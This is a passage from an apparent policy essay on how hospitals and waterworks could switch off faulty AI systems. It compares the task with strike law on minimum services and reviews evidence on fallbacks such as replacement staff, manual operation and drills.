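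An agreed minimum could also make people more willing to shut an AI system down. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. He is writing about national infrastructure and offers no evidence from hospitals or waterworks, but the argument is plausible at a smaller scale. A night supervisor who knows the tanks will last 80 hours has much less reason to hesitate than one who fears they will be empty by morning.

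Withdrawing AI in steps is harder when several functions share the same software. A single language model might summarise patients' records, draft letters and help to rank patients in the emergency department. If the hospital can only turn the whole model on or off, it cannot carry out a partial withdrawal. Even with separate switches, a fault in the shared model may affect the functions the hospital leaves on. Hospitals and utilities would need to ask for separate controls when they buy the software, and to test that switching off one function does not stop or corrupt the others.

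## Do the reasons behind the strike rules apply to a faulty AI system?

Sorting a hospital's functions by how much harm their loss would cause applies the ILO's test for essential services. Whether that test suits software depends on why strike law uses it. Mironi (2013), in *The Rule of Law and State of National and/or International Emergency*, describes a conflict between workers' right to pressure an employer by stopping work and the public's right to safety, health and an uninterrupted flow of essential services. When a hospital switches off a faulty AI system, its patients still have their right, but nobody is exercising anything like the right to strike. The strike rules should therefore suit AI fairly well where they protect the public, but badly where they protect strikers, unless those protections have some other use.

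### What carries over

Strike law is mostly concerned with how a strike affects other people. Novitz (2017), in *The Restricted Right to Strike*, explains that workers may legitimately strike over pay, jobs and even economic policy, and that the limits in essential services come from the strike's effects. She argues that even the rule about officials who exercise the state's authority, which seems to depend on who the strikers are, is meant to keep functions such as the courts running. This focus suits AI, where the harm also depends on which function stops rather than on the kind of software.

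The ILO's committees also read the exceptions narrowly. Italy shows how a list of essential services can grow. Its 1990 strike law covers services that protect constitutional rights. In *Right to strike in public interest services*, Orlandini (2025) writes that the law's reach has widened because it names so many of those rights and does not define a public service exhaustively. The current text, reproduced in the European Committee of Social Rights' *Unione Sindacale di Base (USB) v. Italy* (2026), lists the opening of museums alongside healthcare. According to The Law of Work, a Canadian guide, everyday use of "essential services" expanded to include grocery stores during the 2020 lockdowns, but the term kept a much narrower meaning in labour disputes.

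A list of essential AI systems would probably grow in the same way, since being listed would give operators an excuse to leave faulty systems on and give developers a selling point. This growth would also meet less opposition. Unions complain to the ILO when a government stretches the definition of essential services, but it is hard to think of an organisation with as strong a motive to challenge an overlong list of AI systems.

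The rule that a service can become essential over time applies almost unchanged to a faulty AI system. Italian law also requires agreements to set minimum intervals between strikes when a series of them, called by different unions, would endanger the continuity of the same service. Repeated day-long outages of a hospital's scan-reading software may likewise harm patients as much as one long outage would, so a plan that limits only the length of each outage would not be enough.

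Agreeing the minimum service in advance makes sense for AI for the same reason as for strikes, but a minimum decided early can still be a bad one. Hungary set the minimum at 66% for local and suburban passenger transport and 50% for national and regional transport. Novitz reports that the Committee of Experts found these levels made a lawful strike practically impossible. Italy's usual figure is 50% of normal service. Percentages like these are easy to check, but they suit trains better than hospitals, where doing half the usual number of scans may be enough but could endanger patients if urgent scans are left out.

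### Striking nurses are not the hazard

The most serious difference between a strike and an AI incident is that keeping a faulty AI system running can itself cause harm. The ILO's test measures the harm of interrupting a service, on the assumption that the work is safe when it continues. Nurses who are banned from striking go on caring for patients, but if a government banned the withdrawal of an AI heart monitor that had started to miss emergencies, patients would still be relying on a faulty monitor.

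The best reply is that strike law was never meant to deal with unfit workers. A hospital can send home a surgeon who arrives drunk, even in a country where surgeons may not strike, and it then has to find another surgeon. Withdrawing a faulty AI is much more like sending that surgeon home than like a strike. I think this reply is correct, but accepting it means giving up a large part of the comparison, because the ban on strikes in essential services then has no counterpart for AI.

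The top tier could instead become a duty never to withdraw the AI from a life-critical function without a substitute, such as staff, simpler equipment or a neighbouring hospital. Strike law could not easily adopt this rule, because a strike loses its effect when good substitutes do the strikers' work. The ILO survey treats hiring replacements for strikers as a special problem, and Mironi notes that governments have used soldiers to replace them. When a faulty AI is withdrawn, however, everyone should want a perfect substitute.

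"Never" is still too strong, as a comparison of three rates of harm shows. Let *f* be the harm per hour with the faulty AI on, *s* the harm with the substitute in place, and *n* the harm with neither, and suppose the substitute takes *t* hours to arrive. Leaving the AI on until then costs *f* × *t*, and switching it off at once costs *n* × *t*. If the substitute is better than nothing, there are three cases:

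- If *f* is less than *s*, the faulty AI is still the best option, and the operator should keep it on while the developer repairs it.
- If *f* is between *s* and *n*, the operator should bring in the substitute and then switch off the AI.
- If *f* is greater than *n*, the operator should switch off the AI at once, even with no substitute.

On the invented ward with 20 heart emergencies a month, the faulty monitor missed four and nurses alone would miss ten. If technicians would miss two, the hospital should keep the monitor on until they arrive. But if the ward missed 12 with the monitor on, because nurses relied on its alarms and checked patients less often, the hospital should switch it off immediately. A longer wait increases the difference in missed emergencies between the two choices, but it doesn't change which is better unless the fault is getting worse. Staff will seldom know *f*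 precisely, so a plan also needs a limit on how long they may wait.

The duty therefore works better as a condition on relying on AI than on stopping it, as does the rule Carlucci and colleagues proposed against blocking dependencies. An operator could use AI for a life-critical function only if it could bring in a substitute within a stated time. If it had to stop the AI before the substitute was ready, it would owe patients the best care it could manage in the meantime.

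### A minimum with nobody to put pressure on

In strike law, a minimum service must be large enough to protect the public but small enough to keep the strike effective. The ILO survey recommends minimum services partly to avoid damage "out of all proportion to the occupational interests" of the parties, which means weighing harm to the public against what the workers stand to gain. In an AI incident, the harm of stopping the system has to be weighed against the harm of leaving it on. There is no strike to keep effective, so the hospital has no reason to limit the replacement service and should let radiologists elsewhere read every scan if they can.

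A ceiling is still useful against an operator that exaggerates its minimum service to make the AI look indispensable. The ceiling should limit what the hospital must provide, but not stop it from providing more.

Pressure on the developer may also be useful after the AI is switched off. Perry (2016), in *Strike-Out*, observes that the public's losses often give an employer its main reason to settle. If a public service is free or subsidised, a strike can even save the employer money on wages, leaving public anger as the only incentive to settle. Similarly, a developer could have little reason to hurry the repair if the hospital keeps paying for software that is switched off and its staff are coping. A contract that suspends the fee would put pressure on the developer without making patients wait.

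### Faults come without notice

Strikes usually come with a warning, but a fault in an AI system may appear without one, even in the middle of the night. Italian law requires at least ten days' notice of a strike in essential services, and the provider must tell users at least five days ahead which services will run. A union that calls off the strike after users have been told, without an agreement or an official request, commits an unfair practice.

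Strike notice gives the two sides a last chance to negotiate and gives the public time to make other arrangements. Only the second purpose matters in an AI incident, and preparation can replace much of the warning time, since patients need less of it if staff have rehearsed switching to a substitute. Notice is still possible when a developer retires an old model or a hospital lets a contract end, and a developer has no good excuse for omitting it in those cases.

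Italian law lets workers strike without notice to protest against serious events that harm their safety, a situation close to an AI incident. The text quoted by the European Committee of Social Rights lifts the rules on notice and duration, but does not mention the separate duty to keep indispensable services running. A rule for AI could similarly let staff who suspect a dangerous fault act without notice, while still requiring the hospital to provide patients with the minimum service.

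However, the rule for returning to normal after a strike does not suit a repaired AI system. An Italian provider must restore the service promptly, which is reasonable because the workers are as competent as they were before, but someone has to test a repaired AI before relying on it again.

### One fault at a thousand sites

A faulty model may serve thousands of hospitals and waterworks at once. Under the strike rules, a strike's extent can make a service essential, but the number of sites with an AI fault doesn't by itself change whether leaving the AI on does more harm than switching it off. If 1,000 similar hospitals have the same fault, both harms are about 1,000 times as large as at one hospital, as long as each hospital has its own substitute for the AI.

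Hospitals will often share a faulty AI system. Suppose ten hospitals each plan to call in four technicians from the same agency, which employs 12. Each plan would work by itself, and a regulator who checked them separately might approve all ten. But if the fault appears everywhere on the same night, the agency can supply only three hospitals. The minimum service therefore has to be set for the region as well as for each hospital, and someone has to decide beforehand which hospitals get the technicians.

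The developer may be the only party that can see how many sites have the fault. Italian practice suggests a reason to give it its own duties. Topo (2018) describes how Italy's strike regulator, the Guarantee Commission, applied the law to catering contractors in state nurseries and schools because their work is instrumental to an essential service. A company that supplies the AI for heart monitoring treats no patients, but its work is instrumental in the same sense.

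### When the developer is in a dispute

A developer may also cut off a hospital over an unpaid bill, the terms of a licence or a political demand. In these cases it is using the loss of the service as pressure, so the strike rules fit much better than they do in a safety incident.

When a developer disables a hospital's software, the closest comparison is usually a lockout. Novitz (2020), in *Multi-level Disputes relating to Freedom of Association and the Right to Strike*, draws on the sociologists Claus Offe and Helmut Wiesenthal, who argued that treating capital and labour as symmetrical interests hides an inequality of power. Workers need a strike because each of them is weak alone. A large developer that can disable a hospital's software remotely already has plenty of power, so it has a poor claim to the protections that strikers get, though a two-person company that a hospital chain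 hasn't paid for a year has a better one.

The ILO survey describes an arrangement that would suit both kinds of company. In some countries, a collective agreement makes strikes and lockouts unlawful for a fixed term, and the two sides can go to arbitration instead. A nationwide doctors' strike in Israel ended in 2000 with a similar agreement, which replaced strikes with arbitration for ten years. A contract for life-critical AI could require the developer to keep the system running and the hospital to keep paying while an arbitrator settles the dispute.

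That arrangement must not stop a developer from disabling a dangerous product, so the contract has to distinguish withdrawing a product for safety from withdrawing it over a dispute. Labour law already makes this distinction. Under the US Code (2022), employees who leave work in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions are not on strike. The American labour board applied the rule to metal polishers who had promised not to strike but walked out when a blower stopped clearing dust from their workshop. Their employer should have let them return once it had repaired the blower.

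Mixed motives are harder to deal with. In *TNS, Inc. v. NLRB* (2002), a US Court of Appeals accepted findings that workers believed in good faith that their conditions were abnormally dangerous, and that this belief was a contributing cause of the stoppage. A contributing-cause test would be too generous to developers, because a company could find some safety concern in almost any product.

Unions and regulators also disagree about what a safety exemption covers. In October 2025 Maurizio Landini, the leader of Italy's CGIL union, relied on the Italian exception to defend a strike called without notice, according to LaPresse's *Flotilla, Landini* (2025). He said the union was guaranteeing minimum services and would challenge the Guarantee Commission's decision.

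A developer's conduct would be better evidence of why it shut off a system than its stated reasons. If it disables the faulty version for every customer, including those who pay on time, and restores service after the repair, the reason is probably safety. If it disables the software only at a hospital with which it has a dispute, the hospital should be able to get an order restoring it. Shutdowns ordered by governments are hard to class as either safety measures or moves in a dispute. An order like the American one of June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut off two models, could deprive a foreign hospital of a working system even though the hospital had no dispute with anyone.

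### Who would be owed compensation

Mironi lists four basic parts of any scheme for essential services: the definition, the restrictions, the methods of settling disputes, and the benefits that workers receive in place of the strike. Novitz cites a 2015 ruling by Canada's Supreme Court on a Saskatchewan law that let others designate employees as essential and banned those employees from striking, without giving them another way to break a deadlock. The court held that this violated freedom of association.

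The developer is most like employees who are barred from striking when it has to keep supplying a hospital during a dispute. It can't put pressure on the other side by stopping supply, so it should get prompt arbitration and be paid in the meantime. It would be owed nothing when someone withdraws its product because of a dangerous fault.

Nurses who take over from a heart monitor have a different kind of claim. They do extra work at short notice because of a failure they did not cause, though they haven't lost a right. By the reasoning behind the ILO's guarantees, the hospital should give them extra pay and rest, and some protection from discipline for mistakes they make while overloaded. A hospital could agree on these terms with the nurses' union before it buys the software.

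Patients and water users get nothing from the ILO's compensatory guarantees, because they had no bargaining power to give up. In some countries they can sue over a strike. In South Africa, for example, anyone harmed by a strike that the law does not protect may claim damages from the union or the strikers (*Strikes in essential services*, South African Labour Bulletin, 2010). American courts have generally been reluctant to allow such claims, according to Perry. He proposes that courts respect the balance of power set by labour law, but still expect strikers to take cost-effective precautions against foreseeable harm to others. He would relax that standard for conduct that is part of the strike itself.

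Courts could adapt his proposal to AI by applying the relaxed standard to a good-faith decision to stop a system, and the ordinary standard to the preparations for stopping it. Suppose a hospital switched off a monitor at night and a patient came to harm. The patient could claim if the hospital had arranged no substitute, but not merely because leaving the monitor on would have been better. Managers would then have less reason to fear switching a system off and more reason to prepare for it. However, a patient harmed at a well-prepared hospital would get no compensation unless the hospital or the developer had insurance that paid regardless of fault.

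### Two rival models

Safety engineers design machines to enter a **safe state**, a condition in which the machine does not endanger anyone, when something goes wrong. For example, a railway signal turns red, and a train's brakes come on when the air pressure in the brake pipe drops. This model handles the hazards of a faulty system much better than the strike rules do, because the designers choose the safe state long before an incident and the machine can reach it in seconds without negotiation.

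The safe-state approach is limited because some functions have no state in which everything can safely stop. An aircraft in flight has none, and neither does a ward full of heart patients, so engineers have to provide a backup that keeps working. A safe state can also be temporary. Closing a valve at a waterworks may be safe until the tanks run dry, and the valve's designer has no special insight into which customers should get the remaining water. For AI that controls equipment, the operator should therefore bring the equipment to a safe state first, then use the agreed minimum service to plan the following hours and days.

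Bank regulators deal with institutions that fail while people still depend on them. Since the 2008 financial crisis, they have planned how to continue a bank's **critical functions**, such as deposits and payments, while its owners and some of its creditors take losses. When the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Bank of England arranged its sale to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, and customers kept access to their accounts.

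The bank resolution model separates a service from the company that provides it better than the strike rules do. Its rule on compensation is also clearer, since under European law creditors can claim the difference if they end up worse off than in an ordinary insolvency. European law prevents a bank's suppliers from cancelling their contracts merely because the authorities have intervened, as long as the bank keeps meeting its obligations. A hospital would benefit from the same protection against its AI supplier.

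But a new owner would not fix a faulty model, whereas a deposit stays valid when another bank takes it over. Switching models could easily take a hospital longer than a weekend, because it has to connect and test the new one. The banking approach is therefore most useful when an AI developer goes bankrupt but its software still works, because the hospital then needs only someone to pay for the servers and keep them running.

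## Can hospitals and utilities run without the AI?

Any plan to switch off an AI system assumes that people or other systems can do its work. Hospitals and utilities have seldom lost only their AI, so there is little direct evidence on whether they can run without it. But they have often lost staff or computers, and researchers have studied what then happened to hospital patients.

These cases are imperfect stand-ins for an AI shutdown. A nurses' strike takes away far more than switching off a sepsis alert would, and a hospital that loses its computers loses its patients' records too. But a hospital that switched off an AI system would mostly use the same substitutes, such as senior doctors, agency nurses and paper.

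### Nurses

The most worrying evidence comes from nurses' strikes in New York State. Gruber and Kleiner's *Do Strikes Kill?* (2012) found that patients admitted during a strike were 18.3% more likely to die in hospital and 5.7% more likely to be readmitted within 30 days. The study compared each hospital with itself at other times of the year and with other hospitals in its region.

A working paper, Gruber and Kleiner (2010), had put the rise in deaths slightly higher, at 19.4%. It covered 50 strikes between 1983 and 2004, with a median length of 19 days. Normally, 1.86% of patients died in hospital within ten days of admission. During a strike the figure was 0.36 percentage points higher, or three to four more deaths per 1,000 patients admitted, and 138 more in total.

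News reports said that hospitals hired replacement nurses in 13 of the strikes. Those hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual, while admissions at the others fell by more than half. Yet the death rate rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, 0.31 percentage points with replacements and 0.35 without. The replacements kept admissions up but apparently not the quality of care. Across all the strikes, patients had about as many procedures as usual and stayed about as long, so a manager who counted only activity would have thought the fallback was working.

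Central Suffolk Hospital on Long Island hired replacements for a 17-day strike in 1999, and its administrators said all services were running normally. The union claimed inspectors had told it about six medication errors. When the strike ended, the hospital's spokeswoman acknowledged that working with replacements was not the same as working with people who had been there for five or ten years.

American law requires ten days' notice of a hospital strike, so these hospitals had time to prepare, whereas a fault in an AI system may come without warning. The study is also relevant because nurses are the fallback for a lot of hospital AI. The rise in deaths was concentrated among patients whose conditions need the most nursing, and the same patients would get less care if their nurse had to leave to watch a bank of heart monitors.

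The evidence is limited because more than half of the strikes took place in 1990 or earlier, and all were in one state. Gruber and Kleiner also could not see deaths after patients left hospital, so some of the patients who died might have died soon afterwards anyway. It is unlikely that the results arose because only the sickest people went to a hospital on strike. The study found no difference in patients' age, income or recorded illnesses, and no sign that healthier patients had gone to nearby hospitals.

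### Doctors

Reviews of doctors' strikes are much more reassuring. *Doctors' strikes and mortality* (2008), by Cunningham and colleagues, covered five strikes between 1976 and 2003 that lasted from nine days to 17 weeks. Studies of all five reported that deaths stayed level or fell.

The review's main explanation is that hospitals postponed operations. Surgery carries some risk of death, so a hospital that stops planned surgery for a month will probably record fewer deaths that month, even if the wait harms some patients later. Hospitals also moved scarce staff to where they were most needed, and emergency care remained available during every strike. The review adds that the strikes may all have been too short to show the effects of going without a doctor for a long time.

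In *The impact of health care strikes on patient mortality*, Essex, Weldon and colleagues (2022) combined 14 studies of deaths in hospital during strikes by doctors, nurses and other staff. A patient's risk of dying during a strike was 0.91 times the usual risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.31. They found no evidence of a significant effect, but rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

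The interval includes a 31% rise in deaths, so the combined result is consistent with the 18.3% rise in New York, which came from one of the 14 studies. An average across such different strikes is also a poor guide to any one of them. The review includes a one-day doctors' strike in England, when most hospitals worked normally, and 250 days of strikes in Kenya, when many public facilities closed. By the review's estimate, 98% of the variation between the studies' results came from real differences rather than chance.

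Counting deaths in hospital can mislead when patients stay away. During a 14-day strike in Mombasa, Kenya, in 2014, deaths at the county's main hospital fell by 37.5%, but attendance fell by 67.2%. The hospital had 62.5% of its usual deaths among 32.8% of its usual patients:

0.625 ÷ 0.328 ≈ 1.9

The risk per patient therefore nearly doubled while the number of deaths fell. Neither figure shows whether the strike killed anyone, because the patients who still came were probably sicker than usual and the hospital could not count those who died at home. A study in Kilifi, also in Kenya, avoided these problems by tracking deaths in the whole population through six strikes, and found no obvious change in overall mortality.

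### Why senior doctors make a good fallback

Who took over probably explains much of the difference between the nurses' and doctors' strikes. Of the 11 studies of doctors' strikes that Essex and colleagues reviewed, seven concerned junior doctors, whose senior colleagues could do their work. In a New Zealand hospital in 2006, senior doctors saw every emergency patient for five days, and deaths in the emergency department did not change. The senior doctors already knew the hospital and were better qualified than the people they replaced, while an agency nurse who arrives on the first morning of a strike has neither advantage.

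This kind of cover fails if the substitutes are also missing. Wyatt, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial action and emergency department attendances in England, 2022–2024*, examined almost four million visits to 20 emergency departments. Patients spent 12.6% less time there when resident (junior) doctors were on strike and 5.6% less when consultants were, but 7.2% more when both groups struck together.

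Shorter visits aren't necessarily safer, and the joint strikes covered only four days. But the pattern matters for planning. If a hospital names its radiologists as the fallback for both its scan-reading AI and its AI for sorting urgent cases, and both use the same model, one fault could require twice as many radiologists as the hospital has.

English hospitals also cut planned care sharply during the doctors' strikes, but Wyatt and colleagues found that these cuts did not explain the shorter emergency visits. Having fewer emergency patients in hospital beds explained about a tenth of the improvement during the residents' strikes, and most of it remained unexplained. Postponing operations may therefore help explain why older studies found fewer deaths than expected, but it does not seem to explain how emergency departments coped.

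Postponed care also builds up, as in the example of the hospital that put off routine scans. According to *Evaluating the impact of NHS strikes on patient flow through emergency departments*, strikes led to about a million cancelled appointments in under two years.

The longest test of senior doctors covering for trainees took place in South Korea. In February 2024, more than 90% of the trainee doctors in its teaching hospitals resigned over a plan to admit more medical students. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *The association of nationwide trainee doctor mass resignations in South Korea*, followed one 720-bed hospital on the island of Jeju for six months. The hospital lost 83 of its 84 residents and interns, which left it with about two-thirds of its doctors. Adjusted for the season, daily admissions fell by roughly nine patients, and stays were a day shorter.

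Deaths per admission did not change significantly, but the confidence interval ran from one percentage point below the usual rate to one point above it, and only 3% to 4% of admissions normally ended in death. A rise of 0.36 points, as in New York, would fit well inside that interval. The study is good evidence that a hospital can keep working for six months without its trainees by doing less, but weak evidence that no patient died as a result.

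### When the computers fail

On 19 July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and staff had to repair each machine by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. The researchers detected them with a system they had already built to watch for ransomware attacks, which checked every few hours whether hospitals' internet services responded.

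Of the 1,098 services that stopped responding, 239 had a direct role in patient care, including systems for viewing scans, reading patients' records and monitoring unborn babies. More than half of the 1,098 were either unrelated to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Most hospitals recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48.

Tully and colleagues measured whether computers responded, not whether patients were harmed, and some hospitals may have had workarounds. But the study shows that one bad update can disrupt a third of hospitals on the same morning, so a neighbouring hospital may not be available as a fallback.

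Ransomware attacks, which lock an organisation's computers until it pays, provide better evidence on deaths. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks to the records of Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) quotes the main results. The number of patients fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38%.

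An earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 and used two comparison groups. The death rate among patients already admitted rose by 0.77 percentage points relative to other hospitals in the same state, a result that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and by 1.2 points relative to hospitals attacked later. That is roughly 8 to 12 more deaths for every 1,000 such patients, at least twice the increase in the nurses' strikes, though these were Medicare patients, who are older and more likely to die in any case.

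The draft reports no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so the attacks may have hastened some deaths that would have happened soon anyway. The effects were larger in the 31 most disruptive attacks, where hospitals turned ambulances away or delayed planned care. This is what one would expect if the disruption caused the deaths.

The number of clinicians providing care didn't noticeably change during the attacks, but they had lost their records and some of their equipment, and outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44% in the first week. Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients who would otherwise have gone to the attacked ones, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at the nearby hospitals. Sending new patients elsewhere seems to have been a fairly good fallback, but patients already on the wards couldn't benefit as easily.

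Advance warning explains much of the contrast with doctors' strikes. A hospital that knows a strike is coming can postpone operations and discharge patients who are well enough, but a ransomware attack gives it no time to do either. An AI fault is more like ransomware in this way, so the patients most at risk from a sudden shutdown are probably those already in the hospital.

Losing an AI system should usually do much less harm than losing every computer. If a hospital switches off its sepsis score, its doctors can still read the charts and order scans. The difference is smaller if the AI is the only thing monitoring a patient's heart.

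Hospitals can also be without their computers for weeks. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike outage, gives an average of at least 24 days for hospitals that have to use their downtime procedures after a cyberattack. A plan that covers only one night would be enough for the typical CrowdStrike outage but not for the typical ransomware attack.

### Running a waterworks by hand

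Small American water utilities have switched to manual operation several times after cyberattacks. In September 2024, staff in Arkansas City, Kansas, a town of about 12,000 people, found a cybersecurity problem at the treatment plant and began running it by hand. The city said the water was safe and the supply continued. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, attackers disabled the controller at a station that maintains water pressure, and staff took manual control of the pumps. In Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, a water tank overflowed for at least half an hour before staff took manual control.

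These utilities lost ordinary automatic or remote control, which is more serious than losing an AI forecast of tomorrow's demand. Their experience is encouraging, but the evidence comes from public statements, not studies. The towns did not publish how much water each worker could treat by hand, how steady the chlorine level was, or how long the staff could have continued. A small town may need only a few people at one plant, while a city with hundreds of pumping stations would need people at many of them at once.

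A waterworks that loses its AI could usually switch to the conventional automatic controls that most plants use every day, without going straight to manual operation. This is possible only while the utility maintains those controls and keeps them connected to working sensors. If the AI was relying on a faulty chlorine sensor, a conventional controller that uses the same sensor may make the same mistake.

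In their joint guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below a standard for performance or safety. Operators should list every component that relies on the AI, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace it. Each operator sets its own thresholds. A waterworks might switch to its conventional controller if the AI's chlorine dose differs from that controller's by more than a fixed amount for ten minutes. Staff could then investigate which of the two was wrong without first debating whether to switch.

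The guidance also gives an example of an AI system that could be switched off with little harm. A hypothetical operator wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. If the system were off for a week, the operator would get some warnings late and might do some avoidable maintenance, but it is very unlikely that anyone would be in danger.

### Hospitals without the AI

There is little direct evidence on removing AI from care. The best-known case is the University of Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts in 2020, but the published count of alerts does not include what happened to patients afterwards. Covid-19 was also changing the hospital's patients and staffing at the time, so even a count of deaths would have been hard to interpret.

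In the trial of fracture-detection software for children's X-rays, doctors worked without the software every other day, so they stayed in practice at reading X-rays alone. Alternating days would be a simple way for other hospitals to keep a fallback in use, although they would give up half of the software's benefit. It would not help a hospital that has already dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

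### Losing the skill

Staff can stay in their jobs and still get worse at working without the AI. The main evidence is a colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The study compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after.

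Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

If AI caused the whole decline, then in about one patient in 17, doctors working without it would miss an adenoma they would previously have found. Critics doubt that AI was the cause of the whole decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres' total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths even if they had lost no skill. The centres also did not assign patients to the AI at random, so the patients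 examined without it may have differed from those examined before it arrived.

Another of the study's figures supports the critics. With the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Unless the software made them worse while they were using it, something else had probably changed, such as the workload or the patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The study is a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but it does not prove that AI causes it.

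CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that utility staff, too, may forget how to run equipment manually if they rely heavily on AI, and may miss a danger that the AI has missed. They recommend teaching staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or their own eyes and ears. These checks could help staff catch faults sooner and would keep them in practice for working without the AI. The guidance cites no measurements of how quickly utility workers lose their skills.

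According to the same guidance, keeping people involved in decisions also maintains their training. The Polish study, if its explanation is right, gives some reason to doubt this. Its doctors still held the instrument, watched the screen and made every decision, but they may have lost the habit of searching the whole picture without a prompt. A waterworks operator who approves the AI's chlorine dose 40 times a day may likewise be practising how to approve a dose, not how to choose one. To keep that skill, the operator would have to choose a dose before seeing the AI's answer, or run the plant without the AI from time to time.

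### Which fallbacks have worked, and for how long

| Function | Fallback | Longest good test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee doctors' work | Senior doctors | Six months at one Korean hospital | Fewer patients; no clear change in deaths |
| Bedside nursing | Replacement nurses | Strikes in New York, typically a few weeks | Normal admissions, but more deaths |
| Records, orders and imaging | Paper, phones and nearby hospitals | About three weeks after ransomware attacks | Fewer patients; more deaths among those already admitted |
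| Automatic control of a waterworks | Manual operation | Short periods in small towns | Supply continued; no published measurements |
| AI that marks fractures | Doctors who read X-rays alone | Alternate days throughout a trial | The department kept working |
| AI that watches heart rhythms | Nurses or recalled technicians | None | Unknown |

Senior doctors are the best-tested fallback in the table, and they worked because hospitals also reduced the number of patients. When hospitals used replacement nurses to keep patient numbers up, more of the patients died. An operator should therefore be suspicious of any plan for substitutes to do all of the AI's work at the usual pace, unless they do that work regularly.

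No study has tested the fallback for long in billing, appointment booking or demand forecasting either, but the lack of long tests is more serious for heart monitoring and other work where harm begins within minutes.

### What a drill would have to measure

A hospital needs drills to find out whether its fallback works before a shutdown happens. Deaths are too rare to judge a drill by. Suppose a fallback raised the death rate as much as New York's nurses' strikes did, from 1.86% to 2.22%. By the usual formula, a hospital would need about 24,000 patients with the AI and 24,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The average hospital in the New York study admitted 28 patients a day, so it would have to run the drill for more than two years.

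The hospital should therefore measure the work more directly. For heart monitoring, the obvious measure is how many emergencies the substitutes catch and how quickly. There may be too few real emergencies for this, but trainers can add recorded ones to the screens. A small test would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the substitutes catch all 20 recorded emergencies, their long-run miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, they would have to catch 59 in a row.

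A hospital can run the drill without putting patients in danger. The AI can keep running, hidden from the staff standing in for it, while another person watches its alarms and intervenes if the staff miss a problem that sets one off. The hospital then learns how the staff compare with the working AI on the same patients. It will need this comparison during an incident, when it has to decide whether a faulty monitor is still better than the people who could replace it.

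How quickly the substitutes take over matters as much as how accurate they are. A daytime drill with a week's warning tests a hospital's readiness for a strike. To test its readiness for an AI fault, the hospital should run the drill at night without telling the ward, and time how long it takes until every screen has a trained person watching it. The hospital should also record what the substitutes stopped doing. If two nurses left their patients to watch the monitors, it has to count late medicines and unanswered calls on their ward to measure the full effect of losing the AI.

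A waterworks can measure its fallback more directly, by running the plant by hand for at least a full day and recording the output, the chlorine level and the hours worked. Small differences in output matter a lot. The hypothetical works with a day's water in its tanks could last 80 hours if its staff could treat 70% of what the town uses. If a drill showed that they could treat only 60%, the tanks would last 60 hours:

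1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 days

The drill should last through at least one shift change, because the first crew may include the only person who remembers how to dose by hand. Staff also get tired, so output in the twentieth hour is a better guide to a three-day emergency than output in the second hour.

Finally, the operator has to repeat the drill, because a fallback that works this year may not work next year. Suppose the staff who stand in for the AI on a ward catch 58 of 60 recorded emergencies in March and 49 of 60 in September. That decline is too large to blame on chance, though the cause could be lost skill, new staff or harder recordings. Using equally difficult recordings each time would rule out the last explanation. If the decline remained, the hospital could schedule regular shifts without the AI and test the staff again before relying on them as a fallback.

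## Who should decide, and how fast?

A hospital that has rehearsed its fallback still needs someone with the authority to use it. Strike law has had to settle a similar question about who sets the size of a minimum service. In Italy, employers, unions and a commission of experts decide. In Britain, ministers had that power for a little over two years. English hospitals have no fixed minimum when doctors strike, and have to ask the doctors' union to send some doctors back to work.

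### Italy's commission

Under Italy's Law 146/1990, employers and unions agree which services will continue during a strike. The Guarantee Commission then checks whether the agreement protects the public well enough. The presidents of the two houses of parliament choose the commission's nine members from experts in constitutional law, labour law and industrial relations. Politicians, union officials, employers' representatives and regular consultants to the service providers cannot serve.

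The Commission must hear organisations that represent consumers and users before it judges an agreement. If it finds the agreement inadequate, it sends the parties a proposal, and they have 15 days to respond. If that fails, it holds hearings within another 20 days to see whether they can still agree. If they can't, it imposes provisional rules that last until they reach an adequate agreement. Nobody can block a minimum service by refusing to negotiate, but the process can take about five weeks.

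When the Commission writes the rules itself, it should normally require no more than half the usual service, on average, and a third of the usual staff. It can require more if it gives specific reasons. The limit on service does not apply at some hours. Local transport, for example, must run a full service for the six hours of a strike day when most people travel.

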